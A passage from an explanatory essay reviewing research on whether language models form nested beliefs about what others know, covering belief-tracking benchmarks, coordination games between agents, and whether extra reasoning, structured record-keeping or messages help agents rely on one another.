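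Sobotka and colleagues call what the probe finds an "internal belief", which seems too strong. They train their probes on many games with the right answers supplied, so a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. They tested for this by pushing the network's internal activity in the direction the probe had identified. In a simple repeated game, this moved the models' choices the expected way in about 70 per cent of trials. For gpt-oss 20B playing poker, the figure was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Much of what a probe finds therefore seems to lie between a reason and a belief, because the model has taken the information in but doesn't reliably act on it.

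### Evidence that goes unused

Sobotka and colleagues also varied how much a model had to work out. The prompt described two types of opponent and listed the opponent's past moves, and the model had to identify the opponent's type.

- **One step:** The types differ in how often they play A or B, so the model has to estimate how often this opponent does and compare.
- **Two steps:** Each type has one set of habits for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, so the model has to estimate both.
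- **Three steps:** The prompt gives only each type's payoffs, so the model must first work out how each type would play.

The larger models' accuracy was above 75 per cent with one step and below 65 per cent with two. With three, it was sometimes close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In separate tests, the same models did much better at estimating an opponent's habits and at working out how payoffs determine play. Tom had similar trouble with the bus, when he had both facts but didn't put them together. But some of the models' shortfall may come from weak evidence. The opponents moved at random according to their habits, so even an ideal reasoner would sometimes name the wrong type, and the three versions may not be equally hard for it.

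Stories avoid this problem because their writer can make sure that the text determines the answer. Suppose Mira and Tom read the notice together, and later the manager phones Mira alone to say that the crate will come at eight. What time does Mira think Tom thinks it will come? The answer is seven, although Mira herself now thinks eight, so you have to look back past the phone call to the notice. Without the call, the answer would be seven however many layers of belief the question had, as with the car crash that Edward and Sally both saw.

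You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, found that many existing tests allow this shortcut. In one of them, Hi-ToM, only 2.5 per cent of the questions with four layers needed a different event for each layer. They built a new test, HOPTOM, in which every layer does, and ran it in September 2026 on models newer than those in most other studies. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models answered without extended reasoning:

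| Layers in the question | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 33.0 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 21.9 |

A one-layer question asks what one character thinks, so a model that believes the right answer has a second-order belief. Extended reasoning raised the four-layer average to about 60 per cent, so these scores aren't a fixed limit on what the models can work out.

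You and colleagues then tested which parts of a story an answer depended on in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by blocking the model's access to one paragraph at a time. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event typically made its answer more than 100,000 times less probable.

Many wrong answers would have been right for a question with fewer layers, such as answering "eight" when asked what Mira thinks Tom thinks. At four layers, these made up 75 per cent of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen's. Hiding the paragraph that settled the actual question made almost no difference to these errors, and the answer depended mainly on the paragraph that settled the simpler question.

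This is the best evidence so far that a model can have a reason to believe something and fail to form the belief. The prompt included the paragraph of the story that settled the answer, but the model's answer hardly depended on it. However, the experiment covers only two fairly small models answering without extended reasoning.

A model may answer wrongly even when it has formed the right belief. Claude Opus 5.5 got 34 per cent of the questions right in an open-ended format, but 92 per cent when You and colleagues offered it seven possible answers to each. GPT-6 Sol rose only from 55 to 58 per cent. Perhaps Opus had already worked out most of the answers but failed to give them in the open-ended format. Or perhaps the options helped it work them out, as a colleague might help Tom by asking whether he needs an earlier bus.

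Models also make mistakes about who has heard what in ordinary conversation. FANToM, a test that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what is said. Its strictest scoring gives credit for a set of questions only if the model correctly answers every question about the characters' beliefs and knowledge. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3 per cent. In a 2026 re-run on a fifth of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5 per cent.

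In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard it. People make similar omniscience errors about Taylor and the globe. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in another conversation by leaving out someone who had plainly heard what was said, apparently because he hadn't explicitly confirmed it. A few questions are faulty. In one, a character greets Nina by another woman's name, and the official answer ignores the possibility that he has confused the two.

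All these tests ask the model about the belief in question. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) examines what happens when the model isn't asked. In its game, a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same set of stories in their prompts, so each could give clues that only the other would understand. When the researchers told the models that they shared the stories, they showed awareness of this in their reasoning in 96 and 91 per cent of cases. When they had to infer it from the last three rounds of play, the figures were 5 and 10 per cent.

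GPT-5 had plenty of evidence that the stories were shared, since Gemini drew on them in 83 per cent of its clues even without being told that they were. Gemini had less evidence, because GPT-5 did so in only 20 per cent. Gemini scored slightly higher as clue-giver when it hadn't been told. It seems to have used the stories because they were in its prompt, and that helped it coordinate without any belief about what GPT-5 knew.

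### Two players and four words

In July 2026, researchers at Google put models in a situation closer to Mira and Tom's (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, *Beyond Sally-Anne*, 2026). Their game, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on whatever stands out. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words in random order. They can't communicate, and they win if they pick the same word.

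Suppose player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The game has three conditions:

- **Symmetric:** Each player knows the other's profession, and both know this. The researchers expect "stitches", which suits both professions.
- **Asymmetric:** The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon. The surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is, but knows that the tailor knows about the surgeon. The expected word is "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think about tailoring.
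- **Zero knowledge:** Neither knows the other's profession, and both know that neither does. The expected word is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Ten pairs of professions, three conditions and three prompt styles made 90 games for each model. Across 14 models, from one with a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, that came to 1,260 games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game, whatever the prompt. Most of the other models agreed on the expected word in fewer than half of the symmetric games and in about 20 to 30 per cent of the asymmetric ones. In the zero-knowledge games, most succeeded between 10 and 30 per cent of the time with the most helpful prompt and almost never with the other two. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in those games without the most helpful prompt. Each model played only ten games for each combination of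 condition and prompt, so 20 to 30 per cent means two or three games.

Of the three prompts, the direct one asked only for a word, and the second asked the model to think step by step first. The third, the most helpful one with zero knowledge, asked the model to think about what the other player would do, given what each knew about the other. The two reasoning prompts tended to reduce the number of games in which both players happened to agree on an unexpected word. They sometimes also increased agreement on the expected word, but only the most capable models won more games with the extra reasoning.

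To find out why players failed to match, Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the written reasoning from those games and label the mistakes. In the asymmetric condition, players most often misstated or ignored what the other player knew. In the zero-knowledge condition, they most often chose the word for their own profession as though it would stand out to anyone, and many were also wrong about what the other player knew. The symmetric games had fewer mistakes, mostly strange word associations or invented goals, such as being original.

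Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, so its near-perfect scores may be partly due to sharing the word associations behind the expected answers. Rocca and colleagues hadn't yet measured how well the model's labels agree with human judgement, and no people have played the game for comparison.

### Missing belief or poor strategy?

In the asymmetric condition, one tailor's prompt stated that the surgeon did *not* know who the tailor was. The tailor still wrote, "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon," and then chose "fabric". This clearly fits reason without belief, since the model was told the fact plainly and reasoned from its opposite. Most asymmetric failures seem to have come from player 1 choosing "fabric" or "stitches", as we would expect if this mistake were common.

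Player 2's failures are harder to judge. Rocca and colleagues describe who knows what as common knowledge between the players, but in the asymmetric condition the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's profession, and the surgeon's prompt doesn't mention whether the tailor is aware of this. If the tailor thought the surgeon knew, "stitches" would be a sensible choice. So the surgeon has less reason to expect "scalpel" than the researchers intended, and a surgeon who chooses "stitches" may not have missed anything.

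Other failures look like misread instructions. One tailor in the symmetric condition rejected "stitches" because it seemed too obvious, although in this game the obvious word is the one to pick. In many games, the players also formed correct beliefs about what they both knew but still chose different words.

An agent can also make the right choice without forming the belief. A tailor in the asymmetric condition chose "scalpel" after vague remarks about precision in both professions, and never considered what the surgeon knew.

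The zero-knowledge condition has its own flaw, because players can guess each other's occupations from the words even though the prompt withholds them. A tailor who sees "scalpel" next to "stitches" might guess that the other player works in medicine, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" might guess that the other player sews. Both could then reasonably choose "stitches". But this wouldn't excuse a tailor who chooses "fabric", and choices like that caused most of the failures.

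Other experiments suggest that the weaker models' main problem isn't a general difficulty with matching choices. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions on which people had earlier tried to match one another's answers. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, although they did badly when the obvious answer depended on culture. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model on games without communication. In most kinds of two-player game, several open-weight models did better than the standard game-theoretic benchmark. In both experiments, the players had no differences in knowledge to keep track of. Matching seems to get much harder when players have to track such differences, which supports Rocca and colleagues' diagnosis, though the games differ in other ways too.

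*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a game in which we can calculate what a player ought to believe before taking a risk. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. If he is right, they both get 10, and if he is wrong, they both lose 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but this reduces their payoff from 10 to 5. Or she can switch a light on or off with no reduction, but they have never agreed on what the light means.

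Suppose Bob will guess from the light, and Alice thinks he will read it as she intends with probability q. Using the light then has an expected value of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. This is better than the 5 from removing the wall only if q is above three-quarters. Without an agreed meaning for the light, she has no reason to put q above a half, so she should remove the wall.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was more natural than the other, but it still used "on" for "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean "dog" and called this the natural convention. Gemini seems to have formed the belief that there was no natural convention but failed to act on it, while GPT-5.2 seems not to have formed that belief. Hayler and colleagues point out that failures in this game don't by themselves show whether a model reasoned poorly about its partner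 or didn't notice that there was no convention.

The problem persists in newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played the game almost perfectly but did much worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. They apparently took this as a reason to expect agreement about the light, but the copies didn't interpret it consistently.

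### Can a group of agents tell when something is common knowledge?

All these experiments test agents one at a time or in small games without open discussion. Song and colleagues propose an experiment on whole groups in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*. Song and colleagues haven't reported any results yet.

In their design, several agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and have to unlock a door together. They write to one another in a transcript that all of them can see. Some groups chat freely. Others get a prompt to state what they believe about the key, and a third set gets a prompt to state what the *others* believe as well and to acknowledge what they know the others know. Song and colleagues count the colour as approximately common knowledge when three things happen:

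- The agents' first- and second-order beliefs about it agree.
- They have acknowledged one another's knowledge in messages, for example by writing "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes their mind for three turns.

They expect the third prompt to work best. It probably will by these criteria, because it asks the agents to write the sentences that the second criterion counts. But an agent can write "I know that you know" when prompted, without using that knowledge in any decision.

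If the agents know that everyone can read the transcript, a message in it already gives them common reason to believe that its sender wrote it, much as the notice did for Mira and Tom. We want to know whether they form these beliefs and act on them. But under this design, a team can try the door only after it has met all three criteria, so opening the door isn't separate evidence that the beliefs guide what the agents do.

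## Can test-time compute close the gap for language-model agents?

Suppose the museum agent that books the porter has two facts in its prompt: the crate comes at seven on Friday, and the porters' agency takes bookings only until noon the day before. The agent has reason to believe it must book by noon on Thursday. But it may never put the two facts together, just as Tom never thought of his bus. An obvious remedy is to let it think longer before it acts.

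A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers uses more computation, and it can refer back to its earlier conclusions. Users can ask for this with a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which tells the model to reason step by step, and developers train *reasoning models* to do it unprompted. Another way to use more computation is to sample many answers to the same question and select one, for instance the most common. Or we can select the answer rated highest by a *verifier*, a program or another model that scores the answers or the steps that led to them.

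The case for all this is simple. If an agent has the evidence and lacks only an inference, more inference should supply it.

### Longer reasoning

Test-time compute works well on puzzles that involve nobody else's beliefs. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models 3,000 puzzles that amount to working out, from a list of past settings, which two of up to sixteen switches control a lamp. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer at once, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of switches grew. DeepSeek R1, which reasons first, stayed nearly perfect. On harder puzzles, the models also wrote more and tended to switch from testing every pair to crossing out pairs that a past setting ruled out. Nobody had rewarded them for economy, so Hu and colleagues see this as a sensible use of limited resources that emerged by itself. That may be right, though writing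 more on a harder puzzle doesn't prove that a model wrote no more than it needed.

Longer reasoning also helps models keep track of who knows what. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a game about people who put objects in containers, move them, and walk in and out of the room. The player can then tell someone something, ask someone something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point. Finally, somebody has to name what is in one container, and a right answer earns their team a point.

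When a teammate had to answer, the best recent models matched ten human players at deciding whether the teammate needed telling, even if they had to choose at once. They did much worse when they had to answer themselves. If the player had left the room while others were still inside, its information might be out of date, and it should have asked. No model that had to choose at once was notably better than chance at this, but with written reasoning several recent models did as well as people. (Since recent models can work out a teammate's false belief without writing anything down, visible tokens are a poor measure of how much a model has computed.)

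Extended reasoning roughly tripled accuracy on four-layer questions in HOPTOM, the test in which every layer of a nested question depends on a different event. Rocca and colleagues found that only the most capable models won the four-word matching game more often with extra reasoning.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found nearly the opposite. On Hi-ToM, an older test with up to four layers of nested belief, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 per cent at the highest. On two simpler tests, effort made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, most commonly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning hurts performance on complex questions about beliefs.

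Some of this effect may come from the set-up. Wherever they could, Gong and colleagues limited a model's output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. Many of DeepSeek-R1's longest answers may have been cut off at this limit, and o3 would have been more likely to reach it at high effort. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent when they stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It scored only 55.8 per cent with reasoning switched off, so a moderate amount of reasoning helped a good deal.

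Hi-ToM's answer key is also unreliable. You and colleagues found that each of its 600 questions appears twice, and that for 138 of them the two copies have different official answers. A model that gives the same answer to both copies must get at least one wrong in each of those 138 pairs, so its best possible score is 1,062 out of 1,200, or 88.5 per cent. Gong and colleagues seem to have used both copies. If so, o3 at its lowest effort was already close to that maximum.

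Longer reasoning can still do harm in a way that neither problem explains. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice should pay to remove the wall unless she and Bob share a code for the light. Hayler and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini did worse with longer reasoning, because it more often included the false premise that such a code existed.

### Sampling and checking

Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of answering a question correctly. If we sample sixteen answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 per cent, but we still have to pick it out. Choosing the most common answer won't work if the model makes the same mistake three times in five, because we will almost always choose that mistake, and more samples make this even more likely. Errors on questions about nested beliefs often cluster like this, since many of them are the right answer to a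 question with fewer layers of belief.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, found that majority voting didn't improve answers about nested beliefs, and they trained a verifier instead. They used *dynamic epistemic logic*, which represents what each person considers possible and updates it after every event. Take the story in which Mira and Tom read that the crate comes at seven, and the manager then phones Mira alone to say eight. After the call, the model contains two situations:

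- In the actual situation, the crate comes at eight. Mira considers only this one possible.
- In the other, there was no call and the crate comes at seven. Tom considers only this one possible.

To find out what Mira thinks Tom thinks, a program goes to every situation Mira considers possible, and from each of those to every situation Tom considers possible. It ends up at seven. The logic gives the right answer after each event, so nobody has to mark the steps by hand.

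Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 such problems, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning about them, and used the logic to mark each step right or wrong. They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the verifier, to predict the marks. To answer a new question, a small model reasons through it up to 1,024 separate times. The verifier scores each attempt, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on Hi-ToM questions rose from 47.4 to 81.0 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.1 to 84.5. So the small models could often produce the right reasoning, but not reliably.

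These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the training and test questions came from the same generator and the figures use whichever of four ways of combining the step scores worked best. On human-written stories, Qwen3-4B improved only from 84.4 to 89.4 per cent.

### Recording who saw what

Other researchers have tried to organise the reasoning better instead of repeating it. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose RecToM, a method that builds one person's view of a story inside another's. To work out when Mira thinks Tom thinks the crate will come, the model first rewrites the story from Mira's point of view, leaving out what she couldn't observe and keeping her old beliefs where she learnt nothing new. It then rewrites that version from Tom's point of view. The nested question then becomes an ordinary one about when the crate comes in the final version.

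On 400 Hi-ToM questions, GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent with RecToM and 77.75 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and Qwen3.5 scored 100 and 90.5. GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens per question with RecToM, compared with 600 with the chain-of-thought prompt.

A perfect score on Hi-ToM is weaker evidence than it seems, even apart from the answer key. You et al. found that in 85 per cent of its four-layer questions, the official answer matches either the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. On HOPTOM, RecToM averaged 54.9 per cent across four current models, and chain of thought averaged 55.2. RecToM was a few points better at four and five layers but much worse on the simplest questions. You et al. had to adapt RecToM's prompts for the comparison, so it might have scored higher with a better adaptation.

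Their own method, HOPTRACE, has the model read a story once and write a record of each event and who had access to it. For the crate, it would record the notice (seven), which Mira and Tom saw together, and the phone call (eight), which only Mira heard. A short program then answers the questions. To work out what Mira thinks Tom thinks, it searches backwards for the latest record that covers Mira's view of Tom, and finds the notice.

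These are the four models' average percentages of correct answers on HOPTOM:

| Method | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Extended reasoning | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HOPTRACE | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| HOPTRACE with extended reasoning | 83.2 | 85.8 |

(The first row also covers stories told as dialogue.) Keeping records without extended reasoning helped more than extended reasoning alone. It also took little compute. HOPTRACE used about 4,200 tokens to answer nine questions about a story, and RecToM used about 165,000 to answer five. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes from other experiments that theory of mind depends more on how models structure their reasoning than on how much they reason. The two-level test for common knowledge saves work in a similar way.

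When You and colleagues supplied correct records for 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the remaining mistakes on those questions came from reading the story. Twenty people who tried some of the HOPTOM questions got only 6.7 per cent right at four layers, although they couldn't reread the stories.

The case for test-time compute is fairly strong when the text determines the answer. Current models form many more of the beliefs that a story supports when they get more computation, especially if they use it to keep track of who saw what.

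### What an agent's own thinking can't settle

In these tests, one model answers questions about characters, but the museum has two agents, a porter agent and a door agent, that must rely on each other. To form beliefs about what the door agent believes, the porter agent needs the same premises that Mira needs with Tom. The porter agent's extra computation can secure only the premise about its own thinking.

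This does not show up in the tests because they supply the other premises as rules. Wu and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that a speaker expects the listener to believe a claim. In RecToM, characters who observe an event update their beliefs accordingly and keep them until they observe something new. HOPTOM includes characters who are in the room but not paying attention, though the story mentions their inattention. Nobody tells Mira whether Tom was paying attention at the kettle, and a model that answered every HOPTOM question correctly would be no better able to tell than she is.

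Suppose the porter agent reasons for an hour and becomes certain that the door agent *ought* to conclude that the door must be open at seven. Whether the door agent has concluded this depends on its own computation. Even if both agents were faultless reasoners, neither could rely on the other without evidence that the other was faultless, and doubling both compute budgets wouldn't provide that evidence.

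Extra computation can't replace a message that never arrived, either. But it can lead an agent to notice that something is missing, as it did for the models in Ackerman's game that reasoned before deciding whether to ask a teammate for the answer. Asking loses the player half a point and a right answer earns one, so asking is the better choice whenever the player would otherwise have less than an even chance of being right.

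### Copies, budgets and shared principles

The porter agent might have reason to trust the door agent's thinking if it knew that both ran the same model. It could then expect the door agent to draw the same conclusion from the manager's message as it had drawn itself.

How far the porter agent can expect this depends on how consistent the model is, and Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning can lead two runs of one model to quite different beliefs. But the porter agent could measure the consistency. If it knows the door agent's prompt, it can run itself on that prompt twenty times. If it decides to unlock the door in nineteen of the runs, it has good evidence that the door agent will too. Test-time compute then produces evidence about a partner, but only because the agent already knew the partner's model and prompt. And if the door agent is running the same test on the porter agent, each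 of the twenty runs would have to include twenty more to copy it faithfully, and so on without end.

Simply telling models that they face a copy of themselves has worked badly. When Hayler and colleagues did this in the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Instead, it switched the light on whichever animal it had seen, so the light carried no information and Bob could only guess. Like the small models that did worse with a copy, GPT-5.2 apparently expected a shared code because it had been told it faced a copy.

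Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked pairs of players to name the same thing, such as a city or a letter. Copies of a language model matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. All 16 models were also more likely than people to give matching answers when nobody had asked them to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on the results. Being copies therefore helps models to match, but knowing that they are copies seems to help them little further.

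The manager could instead announce how much computation each agent gets, for example by stating in both agents' prompts that each may use 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Like the notice, this gives the agents common reason to believe that each has that budget. But the budget only allows an agent to reason, and the agent might use every token reasoning about the porter's hourly rate.

A published success rate would be more useful. Suppose the porter agent should book only if it is more than two-thirds confident in the door agent, as Mira has to be about Tom. Suppose also that the door agent will do its part only if it answers a two-layer question correctly. On HOPTOM's two-layer questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 58 per cent with a chain-of-thought prompt and 70 per cent with HOPTRACE. If those rates carried over to the museum, the porter agent should book if it knew the door agent used HOPTRACE, but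 not if it knew the door agent used only chain of thought, even if the porter agent's own reasoning were equally good in both cases.

For common belief, Cubitt and Sugden needed a public basis for the claim that everyone in the group reasons faultlessly. No language model does, but an operator can approach this condition by having every agent use the same method, measuring how often it works, and putting the result in every prompt.

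Hayler and colleagues tried the simpler approach of giving every agent the same short statement of general principles for coordinating with strangers. The agents then consistently chose to remove the wall and collect the guaranteed 5.

### When predicting a partner doesn't help

Suppose the manager writes to two agents that one must book the porter and the other must unlock the door, but doesn't specify who does which. Each agent predicts that the other will book the porter, because that task comes first in the message, so both unlock the door. Or each foresees this, and both book the porter. If they reason alike, thinking for longer doesn't help, because each takes the same steps as the other.

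*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *symmetry trap*. In one of its games, two agents that can't communicate have to collect eight coloured balls. In the competitive version, they get a ball only if exactly one of them picks it, so they have to pick different balls. In the cooperative version, they get it only if both pick it in the same step. Agents that tried to predict each other were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the cooperative version, where they would have succeeded without predicting, but about 30 per cent of the time in the competitive version, where they needed the predictions.

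Choosing at random breaks the symmetry, but not reliably. If both agents pick ball k with probability p_k, the chance that they pick different balls is

- 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²).

The chance that the two agents pick different balls is highest, at 7/8, when all eight balls are equally likely. Each successful step removes two balls, so the chance of clearing the table without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent. The agents have ten steps, so they can still clear the table after a few collisions. In the cooperative version, though, agents that chose this way would agree on the first ball only one time in eight.

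Yuan and colleagues' solution is to give each agent a public role, such as Leader or Follower, and to prompt it to work out from the scene what each ball requires and how to divide the work. The roles alone aren't enough, since agents that had only the labels never completed the competitive version with randomness switched off. With the new prompt, agents succeeded in 99.6 per cent of games across all versions and settings, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that used the same information to predict each other.

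Both agents can see the scene and the roles, so these can serve as a basis in Lewis's sense, and each agent can work out its share of the work without asking what the other is thinking. Lewis's premise about shared standards still matters, because if the Leader counts from the left and the Follower assumes that Leaders count from the right, they will collide. Yuan and colleagues accept that agents with different styles of reasoning may divide the work differently. At the museum, the manager could avoid the problem by writing down which agent does which job.

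Predictions about a partner can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some versions, the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do. In some versions, they wrote down their own beliefs, and a symbolic solver (a program that applies logical rules) checked these for contradictions. The agents then had up to three chances to revise them. GPT-4o did well in every version. Predicting partners sometimes helped the stronger models, but weaker ones often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse as a result.

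The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would surely predict better. But the solver has the same limitation with any model. It checks for contradictions, so it won't catch a prediction like "The medicine agent is about to go to district three" if it is false but consistent with everything the food agent knows.

### Evidence from the partner

Some current agents coordinate well with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models to write programs that play cooperative games. Each model could test its program with a copy of itself and revise it, but could not see the programs from other runs. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs trained the usual way, by playing with copies of themselves, scored 154 with their training partner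 and −55 with a partner from another training run. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 134 with either kind of partner. More capable models did better, and programs written by different companies' models also worked together.

This is a real success for test-time compute, and the models are newer than most of those that failed at the cat-and-dog game. But the models had more than reasoning to go on. They were told that the partner would be another program written independently for the same purpose, which is useful evidence. The games also last for many steps, and some of the programs settle on conventions during play by watching and responding to the partner, whereas the museum's agents have only one Friday morning.

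They can send each other messages, though. Suppose the door agent writes in a channel they both read, "I'll unlock the loading door at 6:55." The porter agent now has evidence that the door agent read the manager's message, drew the right conclusion and means to act on it. Tom's "Then I'll have to get the early bus" gave Mira the same kind of evidence. The message is about a dozen tokens long, and the porter agent couldn't have got that evidence from an hour of its own reasoning.

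*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two games that show the difference. In each, two agents chose for thirty rounds whether to cooperate or defect. In the silent game, one agent defected in round six to see how the other would react. They then fell out of step, one forgiving while the other retaliated. By round twenty each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds sixteen and seventeen, then used a shared signal to resume cooperating together in round eighteen. Two games are weak evidence, but the silent agents lacked information rather than reasoning, since they had only each other's moves to reason from and read those moves as hostile.

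A bare "Understood" from the door agent would be weaker evidence, like Tom's "uh-huh". The reply "I've set the door to unlock at 6:55" would be stronger evidence than a statement of what the door agent intends to do, because the porter agent may be able to check the lock.
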